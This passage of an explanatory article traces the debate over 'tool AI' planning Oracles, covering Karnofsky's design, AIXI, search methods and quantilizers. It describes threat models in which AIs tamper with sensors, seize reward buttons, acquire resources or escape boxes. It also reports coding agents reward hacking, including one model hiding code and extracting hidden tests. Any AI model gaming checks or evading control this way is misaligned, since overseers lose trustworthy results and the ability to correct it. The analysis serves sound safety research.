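# Non-self-modifying planning Oracles: the design, its parts, and the dispute over whether it is the obvious safe AI

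## What a planning Oracle is and why it was proposed

A planning Oracle is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that works out a plan for reaching a goal and shows it to a person, who decides whether to follow it. The system doesn't carry out plans itself. A *non-self-modifying* planning Oracle also doesn't rewrite the code that sets its goals and methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the phrase in June 2012, when he worked at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013). He used it for an idea proposed by one of the group's critics, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had called it "Google Maps AGI" and "tool AI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, and the proposal concerns machines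 at or above that level.

Karnofsky modelled the design on Google Maps in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The software compares several routes, scores them on such things as distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one on a map. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore the map. Nobody worries that the software will invent a traffic jam to influence the driver, because it has no goal of its own to pursue. Karnofsky concedes that one could fit a utility function (a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher being better) to what Google Maps does, as one could to any behaviour, but he argues that no such number drives the program. He thought the same of Google Search, the chess program Rybka and Watson, IBM's question-answering system. Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its programmers could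 just as easily have had it only list its top candidates with a score for each.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions that differ only in the last step. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably bring about along the way, and which other actions also score well on P. The agent instead executes A. An agent, in this sense, is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal and carries them out itself.

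The design's safety depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from whatever comes after it, a condition Karnofsky stated openly. He believed that nearly all modern software meets it. He also had an intuition, in which he said he was not highly confident, that intelligence as such involves listing options and scoring them before doing any of them. If nobody could separate the thinking from the acting in the first working AGI, there would be no last line to replace. Karnofsky's example was a black-box copy of a human mind, and he remarked that the Institute's safety theory wouldn't apply to that either.

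### The program

A year before the critique, Karnofsky had written the idea down as a few lines of code in an email to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published the whole correspondence. In simplified notation the program looks like this:

```
U    = build_utility(request)
best = nothing yet
for each action a in A:
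    outcome = predict(a, D)
    score   = U(outcome)
    if score beats the best so far, keep a
report(best)
```

Suppose a traveller asks for the quickest way to the airport and there are three roads. The first line turns the request into a scoring rule, here minus the number of minutes. The loop then takes the roads one at a time. It forecasts 31 minutes for the first, scores it −31 and keeps it. The second road comes out at 24 minutes, and −24 is higher than −31, so it replaces the first. The third takes 40 minutes and drops out. The last line shows the traveller the 24-minute road. As a formula, the program finds

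$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} U(\text{predict}(a, D))$$

and then displays $a^*$. To turn it into an agent, a programmer would change `report` to `execute`.

The code has four parts. The **goal step** interprets the user's request and builds a utility function from it. Karnofsky asked only that it understand the request as well as one person understands another. The **search step** loops through every action on a fixed list and keeps the best one. This is easy with three roads, but Yudkowsky later objected that it is hopeless for any serious problem. The **prediction step** forecasts what each action would cause. Karnofsky imagined it using the human method of getting from data to predictions, but with far better hardware and more data than any human could take in. He considered it the only step that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. For the **report step**, he had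 in mind an interface like that of Google Maps. It would break the recommended plan into its parts and show forecasts for different dates and under different assumptions, so that the user could examine the plan before acting on it.

The code deliberately has no line that executes a plan, edits the program, or gathers data beyond the fixed set D. When critics suggested that a good forecaster would need to collect information, and that collecting it is a kind of action, Karnofsky answered that the system could recommend the collection and explain why it would help. He would also allow a small set of harmless actions approved in advance, such as querying a Google service. Likewise, he said, developers could ask the system how to improve its code, read the answer, and decide for themselves what to change.

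### The exchange of 2011 and 2012

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed it off (GiveWell, 2010). But he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to donate. Karnofsky (2011) then interviewed the Institute's staff about everything they were doing.

In Karnofsky's summary, the Institute's fear was roughly that somebody might build a machine vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. The machine would probably have a utility function and act to maximise it, and people wouldn't be able to stop it. Because humans value only a tiny fraction of what is possible, a utility function written without extreme care would lead the machine to remake the world in a way that wipes out humanity. The Institute therefore worked on "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI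 built so that its effects are good for people. The scenario usually also included self-modification, in which an early version of the machine improves its own code, the improved version improves it further, and the machine reaches superhuman ability before anybody can react (a "hard takeoff").

On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky discussed all this by phone with Tallinn. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call, and doubted whether the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply at all to whatever engineers ended up making. Karnofsky argued that if a computer can calculate what the world would look like after various actions, its designers can have it report the result instead of acting on it. He said some people called this Oracle AI, and he saw no reason why it should be infeasible. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself might do damage, because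 a powerful enough system might convert the planet into computronium, matter rearranged into computing hardware, to find or check the answer. He thought such side effects were especially hard to rule out in a system that could inspect and rewrite its own source code. Karnofsky thought this meant the Institute had to assume not only that AGI would arrive suddenly but also that it would be a program that rewrites itself.

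He pressed the point by email two days later with an analogy. Computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight by running procedures that people already understood, only faster and with fewer mistakes. If people came to understand prediction equally well, they could program that too, and the machine would overtake them without changing its own code. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he hadn't considered, and answered it the next day. An oracle too weak to foresee the effects of changes to its own code would not amount to a takeoff, and one that could foresee them and made the changes would be the familiar runaway case. The remaining possibility was an oracle that could improve itself but for some reason didn't. Tallinn called this unstable, because anybody could attach a trivial "master" program that kept asking it questions and acting on the replies.

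Karnofsky couldn't see what there was to restrain. He replied with a two-line program that called a prediction function on the data and a hypothetical action, then printed the prediction. The comparison with Google Maps came on 15 May and the longer program on 18 May. Neither man dwells on the difference between the two programs. The two-line version only predicts what would happen if someone did X, so the user has to think of X, whereas the longer version takes a goal and finds X by itself. This makes the longer version a planning oracle rather than a forecasting one, and most of the later problems concern planning oracles.

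Karnofsky asked which of the functions Tallinn would worry about, and Tallinn named the prediction function. By late June Tallinn accepted that such a machine was possible, "just like an asteroid strike is", and the two were now arguing about probabilities. As Tallinn understood him, Karnofsky was more than 99% confident that the first AGI would be a planning Oracle, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10% simply because so many things had to hold at once, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his view. He thought it most likely that specialised AI would make the Institute's work obsolete before any AGI existed, or that the whole framework would look silly in fifty years. Planning Oracles accounted for most of the comparatively small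 probability that remained. These percentages are unreliable, as Karnofsky himself said that the two of them were not dealing with well-defined probabilities.

The public dispute began on 11 May 2012, when Karnofsky posted his critique on Less Wrong, a discussion forum that many of the Institute's supporters read. In it, he explained at length why GiveWell did not recommend the Institute to donors. The second of his three main objections was that the Institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had seen a draft. He divided the complaints into those that were correct and those that were wrong but that the Institute had never clearly answered in writing, and he put the objection about "tool" AI in the second group.

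Yudkowsky replied on 12 June 2012 in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which dealt only with this objection and left the rest of the critique to colleagues. He copied out the program and called all four of its steps "magical", a word he said he used without prejudice for a part whose workings nobody had yet described. The steps were understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a good plan without trying every plan, and explaining the plan to the user. He argued that each contained a hidden problem of the sort the Institute already worked on, and that a design so few AI researchers had proposed could hardly be obvious. Karnofsky responded in the comments by recasting his design in terms of AIXI, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, so that they would have something exact to argue over. Yudkowsky said that AIXI could not express the kind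 of goal Karnofsky needed, and they did not agree.

### What Karnofsky hoped to gain

Much of the case for the planning Oracle comes from distrust of the alternative, an all-powerful agent. Karnofsky asked his readers to imagine that the Institute had built what it believed to be a Friendly AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% once somebody switched it on. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but he cited a comment about cryptography by Wei Dai, a contributor to Less Wrong. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof was wrong, or that it proved the wrong thing. The makers of an all-powerful agent would be relying entirely on an untested theory, so Karnofsky wanted a machine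 that people could try out first.

First, Karnofsky expected that a tool would have no motive to deceive. A system trying to bring something about in the world may gain by misleading the people who could stop it. But a tool only calculates the best action and summarises the calculation. Neither step is an instruction to increase P, so he considered it a category error to speak of such a program as "wanting" anything. It might still make ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a question and ranking the wrong option first.

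According to the critique, a tool has no driving utility function, yet the first line of the 2011 program builds a utility function. These are consistent if the program uses the function only to score the imagined outcomes of candidate plans, not to choose what its report tells the user. That would no longer hold if the program worded the report according to its effect on the reader, and Yudkowsky suspected that any useful explanation of a complicated plan would require something like that.

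A tool would also make the machine's reasoning visible. The user would see the forecasts behind a recommendation and the options ranked just below it, and could ask for more. This would let developers test goals safely, which is probably the most original part of the proposal. Someone who hopes to run an agent one day could first give its intended utility function to the tool and read what the agent would have done. In the routine Karnofsky described in the exchange about AIXI, the program computes a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects. If the policy looks destructive, the developers adjust the goal and run the program again. If it looks good, they carry it out by other means, and they let the machine do more on its own only after many such rounds. Karnofsky claimed that this would work better than perfecting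 a theory of Friendliness before any AGI existed to test it on. However, the routine can catch only faults that a person can spot in the printout, so testing goals this way is no more useful than the visible reasoning it depends on.

The design was called safe only in the sense that it removes the danger of the machine's own actions. Its user could still do harm with it. Karnofsky told Tallinn that the machine would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about somebody wiring it up to act by itself. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who was willing to accept checks from other people.

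### Three things called an Oracle

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines an Oracle AI broadly, as an AI that only answers questions and does not act. By 2012 Karnofsky had come to think that people who used the word had two narrower kinds of AI in mind, and that his design matched neither.

One picture of an Oracle is a hostile AI in a box. Its utility function is at odds with human interests, and its keepers hope to hold it by force and get answers out of it. The worry is that it might escape, including by persuasion, which is why discussions of Oracles so often brought up the AI-Box Experiment, a role-play in which someone playing a confined AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it.

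The other picture is of an AI that has the goal of answering well. *Re: Passive AI*, a December 2005 message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, proposed instructing an Oracle to find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and to print ten pages. It also said rules were needed to keep the machine from turning the universe into computronium in pursuit of this modest goal. In 2011 Tallinn similarly mentioned an oracle that maximises the probability that its answer is true. Karnofsky thought that a utility function that left a machine "wishing" to be helpful would probably be as hard to write as a Friendly one.

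His own design was meant to be a program with no wants, so nobody would need to trap it or make it Friendly. This sharp distinction was fairly new. In a 2011 phone call he had introduced the idea as what some call Oracle AI, and on 26 May of that year he told Tallinn that he thought of the Google Maps AGI as "a form of Oracle".

Yudkowsky put the word back without arguing for it, but his earlier usage explains why. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, had described the Oracle strategy as having a superintelligence answer human questions in place of acting autonomously in the world. The definition turns on what comes out of the machine, whatever its motives, and a machine that puts out only plans falls under it. A commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* made the same observation: a system that presents a plan and takes no action is basically a question-answering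 system. "Planning" narrows the label to one kind of answer. (Yudkowsky's reply mentions an AI that just answers questions instead of making plans as a separate possibility.)

Yudkowsky also doubted that the program with no wants was a real alternative to the AI that wants to answer well. In a 2008 passage that Karnofsky quotes, he argued that even a question-answerer needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to find out and pick a good answer from an immense number of bad ones. Karnofsky found the passage vague and said it didn't account for ordinary software, which does plenty of optimising without wanting anything. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky restated the point without psychological terms. He described a program with a webcam for input, a monitor for output, and some criterion for choosing what to display, which might refer to the screen, the people looking at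 it, or the rest of the world. On that description, what the criterion refers to matters much more than whether anyone says the program "wants" something, and the names of Karnofsky's four functions don't specify that.

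## Stating the goal and searching for a plan

The first line of Karnofsky's program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, and the loop below it looks for the plan with the highest score. Both steps are easy when the choice is among three roads to an airport. The 2012 argument was about what happens when the request is to cure a disease and a plan can be anything a person might do.

### The exchange about AIXI

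In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky offered to take any exact specification of a planning Oracle and show a neutral judge how its mathematics would go wrong. In the same passage, he praised Hutter as a rare designer who had defined his AGI, AIXI, precisely enough to see, after some discussion, that it would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. Karnofsky therefore restated his proposal in terms of AIXI.

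AIXI exchanges signals with an environment that it knows nothing about at the start. At each step it sends out an action and takes in an input, which consists of an observation and a reward (a number). It considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Hutter sets out the rule for its next action in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In slightly simplified notation, it is

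$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k}\;\max_{p}\;\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^{pq}_{km}$$

Here $y_k$ is the action at step $k$. $p$ is a policy that agrees with the machine's past actions and takes action $y_k$ next. $q$ is an environment program that would have produced exactly the inputs received so far. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. $V^{pq}_{km}$ is the total reward from step $k$ to the last step $m$ when policy $p$ runs in environment $q$.

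Suppose only two programs fit the past, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. One policy would earn a reward of 4 if the short program is true and nothing otherwise, for a score of 4/8, or 0.5. Another would earn 2 in the first case and 10 in the second, for a score of 2/8 + 10/32, or about 0.56. AIXI takes the second policy's next action, even though it gives the short program four times the weight. No computer can evaluate the real sum exactly, because it covers infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell which will ever produce their next output. AIXI is useful as a definition, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence.

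Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky to imagine that somebody had found an efficient approximation of Hutter's equation. The program would use it to compute the best policy, and the developers would then put the program through Karnofsky's routine of reading, questioning and adjusting. Karnofsky specified that the program should print and answer using fixed algorithms that had no utility function.

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the first step, computing the policy. $V$ adds up rewards that arrive as part of the input, so the rule can only score what comes in through the machine's sensors. The traveller who wants to be at the airport by nine would have to state this goal in terms of inputs, perhaps as a camera picture of the terminal with a clock showing five to nine. A fast drive would produce that picture, but so would placing a photograph of the terminal and a wound-back clock in front of the camera,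 and the equation has no term that distinguishes the two.

Replacing the reward with some other function of the inputs doesn't help, because nobody knows what the programs $q$ represent internally. One might describe the world in atoms, another in quantum fields and a third in something no person has thought of. All they have in common is that they predict the next input, so a designer can't identify the part of each program that represents the traveller. Yudkowsky gave a much smaller version of the problem using the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule and some small patterns, called gliders, move across the grid. He said that even with unlimited computing power, nobody knew how to specify a program that would consider every possible theory of how its world worked and still behave as though its goal was to make gliders rather than to receive inputs that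 look like gliders.

Karnofsky answered that ordinary software routinely handles this. Google Maps, for example, has limited inputs but still makes good predictions about real roads. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed every AI would share AIXI's defects. He said he had shown only that AIXI couldn't express what Karnofsky wanted, and that people have to examine an equation closely before assuming it expresses what they want.

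Both seem right about their own example. The programmers of Google Maps supplied the roads, junctions and travel times themselves, so its goal refers to travel time on roads before the program runs. Hutter deliberately gives AIXI nothing of the kind. A general planner would fall somewhere in between, and the more of its world model it works out for itself, the less sure its designers can be which part of that model their goal refers to. In 2012 nobody had a formal version of the goal step for a general planner, though this difficulty doesn't make the step impossible.

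A post on Less Wrong, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, considers two repairs. The first gives a single score to the whole history of actions and observations. The designers could then penalise actions that look like tampering with the sensors, but the machine would exploit any flaw in the penalties. The second repair, which the post recommends, scores the environment program itself together with the actions, as $U(q, y_{1:m})$. This planner gains nothing by fooling its camera, because the score depends on the whole world that $q$ computes, and the camera is only part of that world. But the designers must now write a $U$ that can take any program, find the traveller inside it and check where he is, which is the glider problem again.

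Mathematicians are still working on the first approach. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a broad class of utility functions and prove that a best policy exists for them. They do this partly because getting AI to pursue intended goals may require a utility function that a user can specify. These utility functions still apply to histories of actions and inputs, so the difficulty Yudkowsky raised remains.

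### What language models changed

In 2012 no program came close to understanding requests as well as a person does, which the goal step requires. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, now come very close for everyday requests. Someone who asks one for the quickest way to the airport doesn't have to define "airport" or add that they want to arrive safely. They can also just say "me", without having to locate themselves in the model's representation of the world. In practice this avoids much of the problem with AIXI, although it isn't a formal solution.

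In the goal step, the program has to understand the request and then use that understanding to score the candidates in its search. In practice, developers often compute a cruder score, such as whether a piece of software passes a set of tests. A system can do very well on the tests while missing a purpose that it could have explained perfectly in English.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and a set of tests that the agent could run as often as it liked. The researchers withheld a second set of tests, which combined the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the hidden ones required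 both in one query. The specification covered everything in the hidden tests, so a solution that followed it should have passed both sets.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. On tasks of under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points, but on tasks of over 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

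Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is for. This seems too strong. An agent that honestly tried to build a kernel but couldn't make the parts work together would show the same gap. The weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if a good part of the gap came from plain failure. The lookup table is harder to explain as an honest failure.

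A June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol gives clearer evidence of deliberate shortcuts. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, counted a model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation for the model also acknowledges cheating.

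There was so much cheating that METR couldn't say how capable the model was. It usually reports a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time:

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

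METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so more careful wording might eliminate some of this behaviour.

The model in METR's tests was an agent that submitted its own work. A planning Oracle would have printed the exploit for somebody to read, and the reader might well have rejected it (how often people can spot exploits is a matter for the report step). But the search would still have found the exploit, because if plans are scored on whether they pass the tests, an exploit that passes them counts as a good plan. Language models have solved more of the goal step than Yudkowsky had reason to expect in 2012, but they haven't made the score that drives the search match what the user meant.

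### Why a planner can't try every plan

Even if Karnofsky's program could score plans perfectly, its loop couldn't finish, because there are far too many possible plans. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, which is modest for curing a disease, there are $10^{20}$ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years, and ten more steps would multiply that time by ten billion.

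Hutter had acknowledged this for his own setting in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, where he imagines a machine that lives for about $2^{32}$ (four billion) steps and exchanges messages of tens of thousands of bits at each one. He puts the number of possible input and output pairs at around $2^{65536}$, which has almost 20,000 digits, and remarks that the machine's life is far too short to try every output. His equation takes the maximum as already found.

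Google Maps doesn't check every route either. Yudkowsky said that if he were designing it he would start with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search method, and move to a faster version if that was too slow. A* keeps a list of the places it has reached. For each place it adds the cost of getting there, $g$, to an estimate of the cost still to come, $h$, and it always continues from the place with the lowest total. If $h$ never overestimates, the first complete route that comes to the top of the list is the cheapest one there is. *Weighted* A* multiplies the estimate by some number $w$ greater than 1:

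$$f = g + w \cdot h$$

This favours places that look close to the goal, and usually finds a route sooner.

In this example, two roads leave the start, S. One covers a distance of 4 to A, which is 6 from the goal. The other covers a distance of 8 to B, which is 3 from the goal. The estimate of the remaining distance is correct for A, at 6, but too low for B, at 1. The best route goes through A and has a total distance of 10, compared with 11 through B.

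| Place | Cost so far ($g$) | Estimate ($h$) | $f$ with $w=1$ | $f$ with $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Goal, through B | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Goal, through A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary A* ($w=1$) starts with B, because B's total of 9 is less than A's 10, and finds a route that costs 11. Since A's total is less than 11, the search continues from A, finds the route that costs 10 and returns it. With $w=2$, the search also starts with B and finds the route that costs 11. But A's total is now 16, which is more than 11, so the search returns that route without looking at the road from A to the goal.

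Weighted A* guarantees only that the cost of its answer is at most $w$ times the lowest possible cost, which here allows a cost of up to 20. Even if the estimate $h$ for B had been its true value of 3, B's total would have been 14, still below 16, and the search would have returned the same route.

The two runs used the same goal, map and costs but different search methods, and they gave the traveller different roads. Yudkowsky argued that the search method can change the result in this way for any planner that has to finish in a reasonable time, even one that perfectly predicts the cost of each plan it examines. For a problem as open as "figure out how to do X", he expected the program to find a good answer at best, and which one it found would depend on what its methods made easy to find as well as on its utility function.

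This complicates the testing routine Karnofsky wanted. When developers read a printed plan and find it harmless, they have tested a goal and a search method together. If they later install a faster search, or give the old one more time, it may produce a different plan for the same goal, one nobody has looked at.

In the *SpecBench* experiments, a recent example, Zhao and colleagues ran the same coding agents inside three search procedures. One branched out from the most promising program so far, another kept revising a single program, and the third did the same but kept the best version. The visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, but the hidden scores differed a good deal. OpenAI's Codex did best on the hidden tests with the branching search, while OpenCode, another agent, had its largest gap between visible and hidden scores with that search. Anthropic's Claude Code had a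 gap of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three. So a developer who looked only at the visible scores could not have known which search to use.

### The Rubik's Cube argument

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard the search step can be when everything else is easy. Everyone agrees what a solved cube looks like, and a computer can work out exactly what any turn will do. The hard part is finding a short sequence of turns that solves the cube from any of its about 43 quintillion ($4.3 \times 10^{19}$) positions.

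He wrote that it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. The dates support this. The cube went on sale around the world in 1980. A counting argument soon showed that some positions need at least 18 moves, though it didn't identify one. As Wikipedia explains, there are more positions than anyone can reach from a solved cube in 17 moves. In 1995 Michael Reid proved that the "superflip", in which every corner is correct and every edge piece is in its place but flipped, needs 20.

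In 2010 Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge proved that 20 moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's Cube. They divided the positions into about 2.2 billion sets, used symmetries and overlaps to reduce these to roughly 56 million, and worked through them on computers at Google, using about 35 years of processor time. For each position they looked only for a solution of 20 moves or fewer, which is much quicker than finding the shortest one.

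Yudkowsky added that "we still can't compute the actual, minimum solution to all Cubes". This is true of all the cubes together but misleading about any single cube, because Korf's *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (1997) had already reported the shortest solutions to randomly scrambled cubes, with a median length that appeared to be 18 moves. His program used a version of A* that needs little memory, and it took its estimate $h$ from large tables of the exact number of moves needed to solve part of the cube. Solving the whole cube can't take fewer moves than solving part of it, so the estimate is never too high, and the first solution the program finds is a shortest one.

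A computer can find the exact distance from a given position to the solved cube, but only by a long search. Grumser (2022), in a thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, calls this an extremely hard task even for a computer. Grumser built nearly a terabyte of tables to test Korf's conjecture that the work shrinks in proportion as the tables grow, and found that the conjecture still held.

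Korf's solver slightly weakens Yudkowsky's example but supports the general argument. People found the shortest solutions for individual cubes because the rules are fixed and fully known, and because somebody worked out a good way to estimate how many moves remain. Nobody has a similar way to estimate how many steps remain between today's medicine and a cure for a disease.

The argument was also a reply to Karnofsky's idea of running the human method of prediction on better hardware. A human brain, however fast, doesn't find 20-move solutions by its native way of planning. People found them by studying the puzzle's structure for decades and then writing a program that works quite differently from the way a person thinks about cubes. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to outdo humanity would have to do original computer science and write its own code. A later commenter, Eli, questioned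 this step and called it the crux of the argument.

### Whether the plan is dangerous or only its execution

The search step might find plans that no person would have thought of. Karnofsky's case for safety depends on the difference between showing such a plan and carrying it out, but his critics thought that most of the danger was already in the plan.

Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument in his discussion of tool AI in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He agrees that ordinary software is safe in the way Karnofsky describes, noting that no part of Excel has a secret goal of taking over the world. But ordinary software follows steps written by a programmer who understood the task. As AI improves, programmers can hand over more of that work. In the extreme case, they only state a formal test for success, and the machine searches until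 it finds something that passes.

Bostrom sees two places where this could go wrong. The first is the search, which may find a solution that passes the test in a way nobody intended. Even crude search methods do this. He describes an experiment that used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly makes random changes to a design and keeps the best versions. It had to produce an oscillator (a circuit with a regularly repeating signal) without the component normally used to make one. The winning circuit was a makeshift radio that amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. It passed the researchers' test because its output oscillated. A more powerful search looks through more solutions and will find stranger ones.

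The other danger arises during the search. A sophisticated program may plan its own work, deciding which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing time. This is also a search for a plan, with its own test for success, such as a high chance of finding an answer before the deadline. One plan that would pass is to acquire more computers and get rid of anybody who might interrupt. This could do harm even if nobody read or approved the final answer. Bostrom concluded that if a powerful search might produce purposeful behaviour by accident, it could be better to build an agent on purpose, with its values clearly separated from its beliefs, because people could then predict at least something about what it would do.

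The first danger applies to any planning Oracle, while the second depends on the Oracle's design. A program with only the search loop and a fixed data set can plan to acquire more computers, but it has no code to carry out that plan. A planner that can start other programs, run experiments or rent computing power during its search does have such code. Karnofsky's design excluded most of these abilities.

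Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky argued over the same question in September 2021, and MIRI published the transcript as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. Ngo described an AI that takes a hypothetical scenario and says what the best plan for some goal would be. This AI has to reason about consequences, but he thought it was quite different from an AI that chooses what to say to achieve its own goals. The first has the same problem-solving skill as the second but doesn't use it to pursue goals of its own. Ngo would call only the second a consequentialist, meaning a system that picks its actions for their results.

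This is Karnofsky's distinction in another form, and Ngo hoped that it would matter in practice. Developers might train systems that reason extremely well about scientific questions before those systems have any large ambitions of their own. Humans have both the skill and the ambitions, but that could be a result of how they evolved, and training might produce the skill without the ambitions. People could then use these systems' plans and ideas, including ideas about how to make AI safe.

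Yudkowsky accepted that one could coherently imagine Ngo's planner, and that it might be slightly safer to build than the alternative, but he didn't think the difference was large. In his view the dangerous part is the search through possible courses of events for one that leads to the goal, and both systems contain it. If a goal is hard enough, a plan that reaches it has to deal with everything that might get in the way, including people. A search that selects plans for success will favour those that deal with people effectively, whether or not the program wants anything. Somebody who then carries out the plan without fully understanding it is only performing the planner's actions for it. Weaker planners, whose plans people could easily understand, didn't reassure him either, because he doubted that those plans would be powerful enough to prevent somebody else from building a dangerous AI.

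Their disagreement depends largely on whether most plans that would achieve a hard goal are harmless. A planner with no aims of its own wouldn't steer towards harmful plans or present them misleadingly, which matters a great deal if most plans are harmless. But if most are harmful, it will still usually return a harmful one. Neither man had a way to measure the proportion, and it surely varies with the goal. Almost any plan for getting to the airport is harmless, but the same can't be said of plans for stopping every other laboratory in the world from building AGI, the kind of goal Yudkowsky had in mind.

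A contribution to the Less Wrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* takes Yudkowsky's side. It argues that mathematics of the wrong shape is dangerous whatever people call it, and that getting the shape right isn't much easier for a tool than for an agent, but it doesn't deny that a tool might be somewhat safer. That seems to be the most one can say in general. Showing a plan instead of executing it lets a person refuse it, but how much this helps depends on how often the search returns a plan that the person should refuse but wouldn't.

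### Choosing among ordinary plans

One way to make the search less dangerous is to stop looking for the best plan. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, developed this idea in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a supply of ordinary plans, such as those a competent person might write. It ranks them by the utility function, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of these at random, favoring plans that were more likely in the original supply. In Karnofsky's program, this procedure would replace the loop that keeps the highest score.

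The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose that an ordinary plan does harm of $c$ on average, by whatever measure of harm one likes. Then the plan that a quantilizer picks does expected harm of at most

$$\frac{c}{q}$$

Keeping only the top fraction $q$ can multiply the probability of any particular plan by at most $1/q$, so it can't multiply the average harm by more than that. The designers only have to believe that ordinary plans are rarely harmful. They don't have to define harm or know which plans would cause it.

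Suppose that one plan in 10,000 would cause a catastrophe, and that a flaw in the utility function gives this plan the highest score. A program that maximises the score picks it every time. A quantilizer with $q = 1/100$ picks at random from the best hundredth of the plans, so the chance that it picks the catastrophic one is at most (1/10,000) ÷ (1/100), or 1%. That is a hundred times the risk of picking at random from all the plans.

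Something similar already happens when a developer asks a language model for 100 plans and keeps the one with the highest score. If each plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic, the chance that any of the hundred is catastrophic is again no more than 1%. With a million plans, at least one would almost certainly be catastrophic, and if the scoring is flawed, such a plan might well get the highest score.

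Zhao and colleagues found a hint of this in their coding experiments. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. In several settings the worst cases got worse, because more search gave more chances to find a program that only looked good. On this evidence, it makes sense to limit the amount of search even when compute is plentiful.

The method has fairly severe limits. Its guarantee depends on the supply of plans being truly ordinary, and somebody has to produce such a supply. The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. If each plan carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a hundred plans is about 63%. Plans that are harmless when one person follows one of them may be harmful when thousands of people do.

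The worst limit is that the bound becomes useless for hard goals. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure the disease, $q$ has to be around one in a million before the quantilizer is likely to pick such a plan. With the same 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, $c/q$ is then 100, which rules nothing out because no probability can be greater than 1. A quantilizer protects its user well when ordinary plans reach the goal fairly often, but Yudkowsky was worried about goals they rarely reach.

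## Predicting what an action would cause

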